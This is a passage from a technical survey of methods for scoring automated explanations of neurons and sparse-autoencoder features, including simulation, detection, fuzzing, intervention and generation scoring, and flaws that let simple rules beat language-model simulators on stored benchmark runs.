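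1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neurons' activations.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace those neurons' activations with the recorded ones.
3. Check whether the answer changes from 2024 to 2001.

If it does, the neurons carried the year in a form that the model used. The researchers repeated such tests, replacing more neurons each time. They selected neurons by the simulation scores of descriptions that name the concept, by how closely the neurons' measured activations followed the relevant words, or at random.

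Selecting neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as selecting them at random, except for numbers, where it did better than chance but still far worse than selecting by measured activations. Huang and colleagues conclude that using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit would work about as well as guessing.

The neurons did have an effect. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations followed the words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect of replacing the whole layer. But that 20% was hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. An accurate description of one neuron can therefore explain very little of the model's output, because so many other neurons carry the same information.

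OpenAI's ablation score does not fill this gap, because it can be high even when the neuron's effect is tiny or unrelated to the concept in its description.

### How much the strongest activations matter

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the strong activations that explainers usually rely on. They set the neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero one at a time and recorded how this changed the model's accuracy and loss (a measure of its error) on 50,000 images. For each neuron, they then ranked the images by activation, grouped them by rank, and added up each group's share of the total effect.

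| Images that activate the neuron most | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 100 matters more than seven times as much as an average one, but these images are so few that they account for very little in total. Descriptions based on them leave out most of what the neuron does. Together with the drop in human accuracy on less extreme images, this suggests that people understand a neuron best in the part of its activation range that contributes least to the output.

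A neuron's weaker activations can reflect different concepts from its strong ones. One neuron in the last group of layers responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. For the snow neuron, the sum starts with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. They fit the weights to the neuron's activations on images from its whole activation range. To simulate the activation on an image, they use SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to estimate the probability that each concept is present, then multiply each probability by the concept's weight and add the results. The ablation scores are more than three times those of earlier methods. Part of this improvement comes from using up to ten weighted concepts, which are harder to take in than one phrase.

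These figures come from neurons in an image classifier and may not apply to sparse autoencoder features in language models, which are inactive on nearly all tokens. But relying on strong examples is a problem for those features too. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) found that feature descriptions based only on the strongest examples were less accurate on text with weaker activations than descriptions based on examples from the full range.

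### Scoring a feature's effect

One way to address the missing link to the output is to describe and score a feature's effect on the output directly. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature in Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. When the feature is active, the model tends to produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. A description of these texts would score poorly even though the feature has a clear function.

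Their method, intervention scoring, works as follows:

1. The subject model continues a set of prompts normally.
2. It continues the same prompts again while the researchers alter the feature's activation.
3. A second model, the scorer, reads each continuation, and the researchers record how probable it finds the feature's description after reading it.
4. The score is the average difference in log-probability between the altered and the normal text.

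Write $\mathbf{z}$ for the description, $\mathbf{i}$ for a text produced with the feature altered, and $\mathbf{g}$ for a normal one. Then, averaging over prompts and texts,

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\mathbf{z} \mid \mathbf{i}) - \log p(\mathbf{z} \mid \mathbf{g})\big]$$

The log-probability of "words about reputation" might be −20 after an altered text and −23 after a normal one. The difference is 3, so the scorer assigns the description about 20 times as much probability after the altered text.

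The score is only meaningful if the strength of the alteration is fixed. A strong enough alteration makes the model produce the same few words whatever the prompt, and these are easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare alterations that change the model's next-token probabilities by the same average amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the normal and altered probabilities.

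They tested this on features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Descriptions of real features scored higher than descriptions assigned to random features or those for an untrained sparse autoencoder. The intervention scores correlated slightly negatively with scores for predicting where the features are active. But the two scores were for different descriptions of each feature, one of its effect and one of the texts that activate it. The result therefore shows that some features are easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs, but not that a good description of the inputs is a bad description of the effect.

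Intervention scoring also moves further from simulatability. The scorer judges how well the description fits what the subject model has already written, and never predicts what the model will write. Judging the fit is easier than using the description to anticipate the model, as a person would.

### Output-centred descriptions

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue for describing both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. In their example, the texts that activate a feature are about business and competition, and amplifying the feature makes the model write about war. Either description alone is misleading. Together they suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

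The researchers propose two cheap ways to describe the output side. The first, VocabProj, takes the feature's direction $\mathbf{v}_f$ and multiplies it by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step. The explainer, GPT-4o mini, receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a description from them. This requires only one matrix multiplication, and no search for texts that activate the feature. It ignores everything that later layers do with the feature, which may be why it works worse in early layers.

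The second method, TokenChange, measures how the feature changes the model's token scores. The researchers run the model on 32 short random texts, once normally and once with the feature fixed at a high activation. They then give the explainer the tokens whose scores rose or fell most on average.

The researchers test the descriptions in two ways. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The researchers run these through the subject model and record the feature's highest activation in each sentence. The description passes if the average is higher for the first five than for the others. In the output test, the subject model continues three open prompts, such as "I think", with the feature amplified at four levels, to produce 12 short texts. The researchers do the same with two randomly chosen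 features. GPT-4o mini then reads the description and picks which of the three sets of texts matches it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Descriptions based on activating texts did better in the input test, and the two output-centred methods did better in the output test, often by a wide margin. This held for sparse autoencoder features and ordinary neurons in several language models. Descriptions that another group had chosen for their high simulation scores did best of all in the input test, but the output-centred methods still did better in the output test. Choosing descriptions by simulation score therefore improves how well they capture a feature's or neuron's inputs, but does not guarantee that they capture its effect on outputs.

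Combining the two kinds of information usually worked best on both tests. For Gemma 2 2B, the share of descriptions that passed was 6 to 10 percentage points higher than with the best single method. The researchers also compared the input and output descriptions by hand for 100 features that passed both tests. The two were similar for 41 features and unrelated for 13. For 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description. For the other 23, the two described different aspects that made sense together, as in the war example.

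Researchers call a feature dead if no text in their dataset activates it. Simulation can't score such a feature because there are no activations to predict. Output-centred descriptions also helped to find texts that activate some of these features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features and generated new texts from their output descriptions and the tokens those descriptions were based on. The texts activated 62% of the features from one part of the model and 9% of those from another.

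Both tests are fairly lenient. A description passes the input test even if the feature is only slightly more active on the sentences that fit it, and the test doesn't include the check Huang and colleagues made for whether the feature is also active elsewhere. The output test amplifies the feature, often well beyond what ordinary text would produce, and the feature may behave differently at normal strengths. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy, which is why they ran it on thousands of features.

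### The distance from real tasks

The human experiments already differed from real use, because they asked people to predict a model's decision. A loan officer can see the decision of the bank's model on the screen and has to judge whether to accept it. Someone can get better at predicting decisions without getting better at spotting the wrong ones.

Baer and colleagues describe a study in which Kares and colleagues compared three methods for producing heat maps. Which method was best depended on whether they were compared by participants' ratings, participants' performance on simplified tasks or automatic measures. Baer and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations made people rely on an AI more, whether or not it was right, and others in which explanations reduced excessive reliance. A prediction test can't distinguish between these outcomes because participants don't have to accept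 or reject anything.

Unlike a decision, which matters to someone, an activation of 7 on the word "plaintiff" has no consequences in itself. It cannot be wrong either, so the test has no equivalent of the items that Hase and Bansal's classifier got wrong. To predict the model's behaviour from a description of one neuron, a reader would also need to know how that neuron's activity combines with that of many others.

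Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, offer some evidence on whether good scores go with practical usefulness. They trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven types and evaluated them on eight measures. One of these is an automated interpretability score, for which a language model reads a description and picks out the texts that activate the feature. Several of the others involve using features to change something:

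- **Removing a false clue:** a classifier has learned to predict people's professions partly from their gender. Researchers delete a few features related to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions.
- **Changing one fact:** researchers alter features to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan, while it should still know that people there speak French.
- **Unlearning:** researchers suppress features related to biology and check that the model loses this knowledge but keeps the rest.

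As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, interpretability scores generally rose for every type of autoencoder, but most types got worse at removing a false clue. Only the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features together, generally improved at this.

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split broad concepts into many narrow features. A narrow feature is easy to describe, so it scores well, but someone who wants to remove the whole concept has to find all the pieces. Sometimes a specific feature also absorbs part of a general one. A feature for words that start with S might be active on 95% of them and miss the rest because other features have absorbed those words. "Words that start with S" would still score well, yet deleting the feature would not affect the words it misses.

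The best level of sparsity also depends on the measure. Interpretability often improves when fewer features are active at once, but the test of changing one fact gave its best results with more than 400 features active on each token, far above the usual 20 to 200.

These trends across groups of autoencoders show that interpretability scores and practical performance can move in opposite directions as dictionaries grow. They do not show that a high score makes a dictionary less useful. The paper's best-known warning is that gains on "proxy metrics" do not reliably bring practical gains, but it concerns sparsity and reconstruction quality, not scores for descriptions. On several of the tasks, baseline methods did better than the sparse autoencoders.

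## Detection, fuzzing and other shorter questions

*SAEBench* bases its automated interpretability score on a shorter question than OpenAI's: which of several texts activate the feature? EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested this question and some alternatives in a July 2024 report. Paulo and colleagues, most from the same group, published a fuller comparison later that year.

Their case for a yes-or-no answer is that a sparse autoencoder feature is inactive on nearly all tokens, so most of the variation in its activations is between zero and something above zero. Someone who predicted the feature's average non-zero activation wherever it was active, and zero elsewhere, would capture most of the variance. The argument is weaker for neurons that are active on a large share of tokens.

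Yes-or-no answers don't distinguish weak activity from strong. Zhang and Wang made 80 synthetic features and gave each a correct explanation and a false one that swapped its strong and middling activations. Yes-or-no scoring ranked the correct explanation first for at most 22 features, while predictions on a scale like OpenAI's did so for 67. Their own method asks the simulator to order three texts with low, medium and high activation, and it succeeded for all 80. They designed this comparison to expose the weakness of yes-or-no scoring, so it doesn't show how often real explanations get the order of activations wrong.

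### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the simulator gets an explanation and five short texts, and returns a 1 for each text it predicts will activate the feature and a 0 for each of the others. If the explanation is "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski should get a 1, and a line about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* should get a 0. Each text's correct label is independent of the other four, so the simulator can't answer by elimination, as people could when they chose between two photographs. A text counts as activating if the feature is active anywhere in it, and the simulator doesn't have to identify where.

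In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the simulator predicts whether all of them fit the explanation. For example, marking "tight end" would be correct, but marking "about" in a sentence about football coaches would not. EleutherAI made its incorrect examples by marking other tokens at random in texts that did activate the feature, and the simulator was very bad at detecting them. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* describes a stored run on Neuronpedia in which the incorrect marks are in texts that don't activate the feature. In that run, the topic alone can be enough to determine the answer, as can the number or position of the marks.

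For detection, EleutherAI used 50 activating texts per feature, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random texts on which it was inactive. A simulator that always answered yes would be right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on the two kinds of text:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating texts judged correctly}}{\text{all activating texts}} + \frac{\text{inactive texts judged correctly}}{\text{all inactive texts}}\right)$$

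A simulator that always answers yes now scores 50%. Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts of each kind, so balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy. Among later papers, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports plain accuracy, and *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports F1. With equal numbers of both kinds of text, a simulator that always answers yes gets an accuracy of 0.5 but an F1 of 0.67, so scores that use different formulas are not directly comparable.

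### Surprisal and embedding

Paulo and colleagues also proposed two scores for which no model answers a question. In surprisal scoring, they measure how probable a language model finds a text when the explanation comes before it, and how probable it finds the same text after the stock phrase "Various unrelated sentences". Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the text, $\mathbf{z}$ for the explanation and $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}$ for the stock phrase. The gain from the explanation is

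$$\log p(\mathbf{x} \mid \mathbf{z}) - \log p(\mathbf{x} \mid \tilde{\mathbf{z}})$$

A good explanation should make activating texts more probable and have little effect on the others. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen activating text has a larger gain in probability than a randomly chosen inactive one. This is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

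Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the explanation and each text into lists of numbers, which are similar when the content is related. The score is again the AUC, computed from each text's similarity to the explanation. A model with 7 billion parameters did not do much better at this than one with 400 million.

### Costs

The savings are large because the simulator reads less and writes almost nothing. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each:

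| Question | Input tokens per feature | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs token probabilities that companies with the strongest closed models do not provide. Embedding scoring would cost about $50.

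Llama and Claude gave similar detection and fuzzing scores to the same explanations, but Claude gave higher simulation scores. Paulo and colleagues therefore think it is fairer to compare detection by Llama with simulation by Claude. Detection is then more than 50 times cheaper than simulation, rather than about six times.

### The word "stop"

EleutherAI discusses a variant of the "don't stop" case, in which a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad and has low precision, because it also covers text on which the feature is inactive. The explanation "stop after don't" is too narrow and has low recall, because it misses the feature's activity after "won't". Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that the terms "precision" and "recall" swap if one instead treats the feature as a detector for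 the concept, as some papers do.

Take the ten words "Don't stop now because the bus will stop here soon", and count each word as one token. The feature has an activation of 1 on the first "stop" and 0 elsewhere. A simulator that reads "the word stop" predicts 1 for both. Recall is 1 and precision is 0.5. The averages are 0.1 for the true activations and 0.2 for the predictions, so the correlation is

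$$r = \frac{1 - 10 \times 0.1 \times 0.2}{\sqrt{0.9 \times 1.6}} = \frac{0.8}{1.2} \approx 0.67$$

If the second "stop" is replaced by "wait", recall, precision and correlation are all 1, although the explanation is as wrong as before.

In a large sample where the feature is rarely active, the correlation of such yes-or-no predictions is close to the square root of precision times recall. If ordinary text contained nine inactive uses of "stop" for every active one, the broad explanation would get a correlation of about 0.32. Cases that contradict a broad explanation lower its correlation whenever the sample includes them, so the bias EleutherAI describes when it calls simulation scoring "biased toward recall" comes from the sample rather than from the scoring method.

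Oikarinen and colleagues tested this on units in image and language models. They started with labels showing which inputs contain the right concept for each unit. To imitate an explanation that is too broad, they added false labels at random until there were twice as many. To imitate one that is too narrow, they deleted half the labels at random. A sound measure should fall in both cases. The table shows how often it did, as a percentage of units:

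| Measure | Too broad | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation on evenly sampled inputs | 99.9 | 99.4 |
| Correlation on top-and-random inputs | 60.3 | 87.8 |
| F1 | 99.8 | 93.7 |
| Balanced accuracy | 53.7 | 98.7 |
| AUC | 59.2 | 95.0 |

Correlation works well on evenly sampled inputs and badly with OpenAI's top-and-random sampling. Balanced accuracy and AUC, the usual scores for the shorter questions, often fail to penalize explanations that are too broad. Suppose a feature is active on one text out of a thousand, and the explanation covers that text and one other. The simulator classifies the activating text and 998 of the 999 others correctly, so balanced accuracy is 0.9995, while F1 is 0.67.

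Switching to F1 helps only if the sample includes that other text. A random sample can easily miss such texts, as Huang and colleagues calculated for "2001", and then "the word stop" scores perfectly on every measure in the table. The choice of inactive texts therefore matters more than the formula.

Explanations that are too narrow are easier to catch, because detection draws its activating texts from the feature's whole range. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature active on "buffer", "buffet", "rebuffs" and "Buffy". An explanation written from its strongest examples mentioned only buffers and scored 74% in detection. One written from the whole range also covered some of the other words and scored 93%.

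### Near misses

Inactive texts that resemble the active ones can directly expose explanations that are too broad. EleutherAI used texts that activate a similar feature, one whose dictionary direction is close to that of the feature under test. For the "stop" feature, the similar feature might be one for bus stops. A simulator given only the explanation "the word stop" would then wrongly predict activation on the bus-stop texts. EleutherAI put the results in an appendix because the method did not properly handle texts that activate both features. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) also choose inactive sentences by similarity. They report that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and that the sentences they choose refute such explanations more effectively.

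McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, also asks that an explanation distinguish a feature from its neighbours. McCann found only 235 different labels among 722 features that people had labelled for an earlier study. One label, "plural nouns", covers 101 features. Detection can give this label a high score for all of them, since it may be true of every one.

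McCann's proposed remedy starts with the features most often active on the same texts as the feature under test. For each neighbour, the simulator receives pairs of texts, one that activates only the feature under test and one that activates only the neighbour. The score is the share of pairs in which the simulator rates the first text as more likely to activate the feature under test. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the method takes roughly 32 times as much computation as detection, and McCann has not yet tried it with a language model.

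It is sometimes reasonable for features to share a label. Many of the 101 features come from different layers, and some may be active on nearly the same words. If so, "plural nouns" lets a reader predict the activity of each one well, and there may be no better description of their inputs. The label fails as an explanation only on texts where the features' activity differs, and the paired texts are drawn from those.

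Near misses also change what the score measures. The explanation "the word stop" gives the right answer for almost every ordinary text, but it would do badly on a test made up of texts where "stop" appears and the neuron stays inactive. A score on random texts estimates how well the explanation works in general, while a score on near misses shows whether its details are right, so neither can replace the other.

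### Writing texts from the explanation

Huang and colleagues' precision test and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test are both forms of generation-based scoring, in which a model writes new texts from the explanation and researchers measure how the unit responds. The model has to find a text that produces a given response, whereas in detection the simulator predicts the response to a given text.

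Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, had GPT-3 write 20 sentences for each explanation, ten related to it and ten unrelated. If $f$ is the unit's response to a text, the score is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(\text{Text}^+) - f(\text{Text}^-)\big]}{\sigma_f}$$

where $\text{Text}^+$ and $\text{Text}^-$ are the related and unrelated sentences, and $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the unit's response to a body of existing text. A score of 1 means that related sentences raise the response by one standard deviation on average.

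Singh and colleagues checked their method on 54 artificial units, each built to respond to a known topic such as sports or crime. GPT-3 proposed five explanations for each unit, and the method kept the one with the highest score. It found the right topic 88% of the time, compared with 75% without the scoring step. For parts of the language model BERT, the method's explanations scored higher than human-written ones in 61% of cases. This comparison favours the method, because it had already picked its explanations by the same score.

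In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) score explanations for image models by generating pictures from the explanation with Stable Diffusion XL and comparing the neuron's activations on these and on ordinary photographs. One score is the chance that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a photograph does. The other is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation for the photographs. They checked the method on output neurons, whose correct description is the name of a class. In ResNet18, correct names scored 0.98 on the first score and random names 0.47. So the test rejects plainly wrong descriptions, but this check doesn't show whether it would reject a nearly right one. *LINE* (2026) still uses *CoSy* as a benchmark.

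Generation can miss explanations that are too narrow, whereas detection with random inactive texts can miss those that are too broad. Given the explanation "the word stop", a model might write "The bus will stop here", which would not activate the feature and so would show that the explanation is too broad. Given "stop after don't", it would write only texts that activate the feature, so the test would not show that the explanation omits "won't stop". Oikarinen and colleagues found this bias in both kinds of score that *CoSy* uses. When they deleted half the correct labels, one score fell for only 53% of units and the other for only 60%. They suggest combining generated texts, which test precision, with existing texts that test recall, as Huang and colleagues did in their audit.

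A low score has several possible causes. EleutherAI had a model write ten texts for each of 300 explanations, and for a significant fraction of the explanations, none of the texts activated the feature. The explanation may have left out necessary context, or the model may have written poor examples. The feature may also fail to activate on relevant text because narrower features have absorbed part of it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests for such failures without using an explanation.

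### Predicting and matching

All of these questions are easier to automate than to give to people, but most have a counterpart among the human experiments:

| Question | Closest task with people | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Clicking where a feature will be active in a new image | Predicting activity within an item |
| Detection | Choosing the photograph that activates a unit | Predicting activity for a whole item, or matching its topic |
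| Fuzzing | Checking a recommendation against a set of rules | Checking an answer that someone else proposes |
| Surprisal | None | Predicting the text itself |
| Embedding | None | Measuring similarity |
| Generation | Changing an input until the model's output changes | Finding an input that produces a given response |

The generation task is close to counterfactual simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim first described it, because the model has to work backwards from the response. Embedding scoring and intervention scoring are both matching tasks, and embedding scoring resembles DreamSim's comparisons of photographs.

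Detection is harder to classify. It has the form of forward simulation with a yes-or-no output, but the prompt that Paulo and colleagues used does not mention a model whose behaviour the simulator should predict. They presented the explanation as a property of text, such as "male pronouns", and asked the simulator which examples have it. The simulator therefore gives only its own judgement of whether a text fits a label, whereas participants in the experiment by Novoa-Paradela and colleagues had to set aside their own judgement of a review and predict the model's.

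If the explanation is precise, both tasks have the same answer. But when the inactive texts are random, the simulator can usually succeed by matching the general topic, without applying the details of the explanation. With near misses, the details matter, so detection is closer to real prediction. Even then, it differs from predicting whether a feature is active on ordinary text, where the correct answer is almost always no.

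### How well the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues scored the same 800 explanations in five ways. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores:

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Fuzzing | – | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | – | – | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Embedding | – | – | – | 0.79 |

The methods can be ordered from questions about single tokens to comparisons of whole texts. Each agrees well with the next in this order and less well with those further away. Fuzzing is therefore a reasonable substitute for simulation, but embedding and surprisal are not. In the earlier report, EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of detection and fuzzing scores. It found no correlation between detection and fuzzing scores for explanations written from random activating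 examples, so even the agreement between these two methods may depend on the set-up.

Scores for the same feature can differ widely between methods. One explanation, "verbs that link a subject to additional information ...", got 0.90 in fuzzing because the simulator recognised marked words such as "is" as linking verbs. It got 0.43 in detection because such verbs also occur in many texts that don't activate the feature. An explanation about web addresses with query parameters got 0.97 in fuzzing and 0.19 in simulation. The simulator could distinguish marked addresses from other marked text, but it couldn't predict which part of an address would activate the feature. For a feature that is active on words like "plus", simulation gave 0.73 but embedding gave 0.43, because a sentence containing "plus" can be about anything.

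People also rated 81 of the explanations on a four-point scale for how well each fitted particular texts. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation, 0.59 with detection, 0.34 with surprisal and 0.32 with embedding. The raters compared explanations with texts, as the simulator does in detection. Nobody tested whether the raters could predict the features.

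## What can be scored without reading the explanation

Hase and Bansal scored an explanation only by how much it improved students' accuracy. Researchers who study explanations of a model's decisions have often made the same before-and-after or with-and-without comparison when a model, instead of a person, reads the explanations. Hong and Roth had both people and language models predict GPT-4's answers before and after seeing its explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains one simulator with explanations and another without, and counts only the difference between their scores.

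Scores for neurons and features usually come without such a comparison. An explanation might get 0.84 in fuzzing, and the only baseline is the 0.5 that a simulator would get by guessing. That baseline can be too low. Although general knowledge doesn't tell anyone when a feature is active, the way researchers build the test items can give hints. In Borowski and colleagues' experiment, people without reference images were close to chance, but in two later experiments, such hints helped people without a useful explanation to be right up to 60% of the time.

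As a control, Paulo and colleagues scored features with random explanations and got a median of 0.51 in both fuzzing and detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for explanations written for those features. So their simulator's answers depended on the explanation. But this control doesn't show how the simulator would score with no explanation. A simulator given the explanation "web addresses" will judge items by whether they contain web addresses, and may score near chance even if the items contain some other clue to the answers. Researchers have to look for such clues directly.

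In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (December 2026), Xupeng Chen wrote simple rules that answer items from the way they were built: the positions of the tokens, which tokens are marked, and which excerpt a token comes from. The rules use neither the explanation nor the words of the text. Chen then compared the rules' scores with those of simulators on the same items.

### Counting the marks

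Neuronpedia stores the results of many fuzzing runs. A typical run for a GPT-2 feature has 25 short texts, of which 20 activate the feature and five do not. The code marks tokens as follows:

1. In each activating text, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text.
2. It counts the tokens with any activation above zero in each activating text, averages the counts over the run and rounds up. Call the result $n$.
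3. In each inactive text, it marks $n$ tokens at random.

Suppose every activating text has activations of 10, 2 and 1 on three tokens and zero on the rest. Only the token with activation 10 reaches the 30% threshold, so each activating text has one mark. But each inactive text gets three marks, because three tokens are active in each activating text. Anyone who notices this can answer every item by counting the marks.

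The designers apparently meant the two kinds of text to look alike. In EleutherAI's 2024 report, the number of marks in a wrongly marked text equals the average number of marked tokens. According to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, inactive texts have random tokens highlighted "with the same proportion" as activating ones. But the code counts all active tokens, including those too weakly active to be marked. In the GPT-2 runs, inactive texts have 3.6 marks on average and activating texts have 1.9.

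Chen's main rule is to answer yes unless the text has exactly $n$ marks. The table compares the balanced accuracy of this rule with that of two other rules and the language models whose answers Neuronpedia stores. The GPT-2 column covers 1,001 runs on 500 features, and the Gemma column covers 27 runs on 12 features.

| Rule for answering yes | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| The number of marks is not $n$ | 0.969 | 0.981 |
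| The text has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the run | 0.905 | 0.837 |
| The marks form one unbroken stretch | 0.924 | 0.730 |
| *Language models with the explanation* | 0.838 | 0.794 |

The first rule has an unfair advantage because $n$ comes from the feature's recorded activations, which a simulator is not given. The other two rules use only the marks. Chen found these two after looking at the data, then tested them unchanged on 500 more GPT-2 features, where they scored 0.902 and 0.913, against 0.844 for the language models. On Gemma, the second rule's lead over the models is well within the margin of error, and the third rule scores lower than the models.

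Neuronpedia stores the models' answers but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the code. They are probably right, because the code also shuffles each run, and the rebuilt order matched the stored order in all 2,030 runs that Chen checked. The order depends on $n$ and the random seed. When Chen changed $n$ by one, the orders matched in only 18% of runs.

The positions of the marks also help distinguish activating texts from inactive ones. The code restarts its random number generator for every inactive text, so the marks fall in the same places each time. These places almost never include the middle token, which is marked in nearly every activating text. Answering yes when the middle token is marked scores 0.979 on the GPT-2 runs. If the positions in inactive texts were truly random, this rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models.

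EleutherAI's current software has another flaw of this kind. It marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every inactive text, but Chen found that token marked in only 4.3% of activating texts. Answering yes unless that token is marked scores 0.978. None of these rules apply to *SAEBench*, because it uses detection, which shows texts without marks.

Chen also gives an upper limit for any rule that uses only the marks:

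$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \mathrm{TV})$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap, over all properties of the marks, between the share of activating texts with a property and the share of inactive texts with it. If every inactive text has three marks and 10% of activating texts do, the gap is 90 percentage points (assuming no other property separates them better) and the limit is 0.95. If both kinds of text have the same distribution of marks, the gap is zero and no such rule can beat 0.5.

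### Peaks in the middle and excerpts at the top

Simulation scoring doesn't mark any tokens, but the way researchers cut the text can still help a simulator score well without the explanation. Neuronpedia's GPT-2 examples are 17-token windows around the feature's strongest activation, and the peak is on the ninth token in 91.3% of the activating windows. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on only the ninth token of 20 windows and is inactive in five others. Predicting 1 on the ninth token of all 25 windows and 0 elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.89. Real features are often active on several tokens or peak elsewhere, but the same prediction still scores 0.732 on average. It scores 0.003 in the Gemma runs, which use 127-token windows where the peak can be anywhere.

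Chen trained a small simulator on the 17-token windows to predict which tokens activate a feature. On features not seen in training, it scored 0.526 with their explanations, while the same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. This is close to Hase and Bansal's comparison, except that it uses two separately trained simulators instead of testing one student before and after seeing explanations. By their standard, the explanations account for the 0.088 difference. Always predicting the ninth token would have scored 0.716 on the same windows, so neither simulator had fully learned where the peaks are.

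OpenAI's top-and-random test sets have a different weakness. A simulator can score well on them by telling top excerpts from random ones, without finding the right tokens. For example, suppose the activations are 0, 8, 0, 0 in one excerpt and 0, 0, 0, 0 in another. Predicting 2 for every token in the first and 0 for every token in the second gives a correlation of 0.38, even though the predictions don't show which token is active.

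The 2 and 0 in this example are the true average activations of the two excerpts. Chen calls such a prediction the sequence-mean oracle. On 400 of OpenAI's neurons it scores 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. Nobody could make this prediction in a real test, because it requires the true activations. Its score is the highest possible for predictions that are the same on every token of an excerpt.

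A cruder version uses only the order of excerpts in OpenAI's files, which list the five most strongly activating excerpts first. It predicts 1 throughout those five and 0 throughout the rest. It scores 0.227 and beats GPT-4, which did not see this order, on 287 of the 400 neurons.

Credit for telling excerpts apart is not always undeserved. The description "legal terms" is a good reason to expect more activity in an excerpt about a lawsuit. The problem is that one correlation mixes this credit with the credit for finding the right tokens. Chen separates them with a standard identity:

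$$r = \sqrt{(1-v)(1-\hat{v})}\; r_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{v\,\hat{v}}\; r_{\text{between}}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each excerpt's average, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the true and predicted excerpt averages, weighted by excerpt length. The share of the variance in the true activations that lies between excerpts is $v$, and $\hat{v}$ is the same share for the predictions.

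The split matters when comparing simulators. Chen gave GPT-4's descriptions of the 400 neurons to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.197, 0.037 more than GPT-4. About 0.027 of this lead came from telling excerpts apart and only 0.010 from finding active tokens within them. GPT-4 was slightly ahead on rank correlation, though the difference could be due to chance.

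### A stricter standard

Chen proposes to count a score as evidence about an explanation only if it meets two conditions. Let $S$ be the best score that any explanation-free rule gets on the same items, $e$ the real explanation and $\tilde{e}$ a shuffled one, which belongs to another feature. Then

$$\text{score}(e) > S \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{score}(\tilde{e}) \le S$$

The first condition rules out scores that someone could get from how the items were constructed. The second checks that the simulator loses its advantage when the explanation is wrong. A simulator that ignores the explanation and guesses from the text might meet the first condition, but it would fail the second because it would score just as well with a shuffled explanation.

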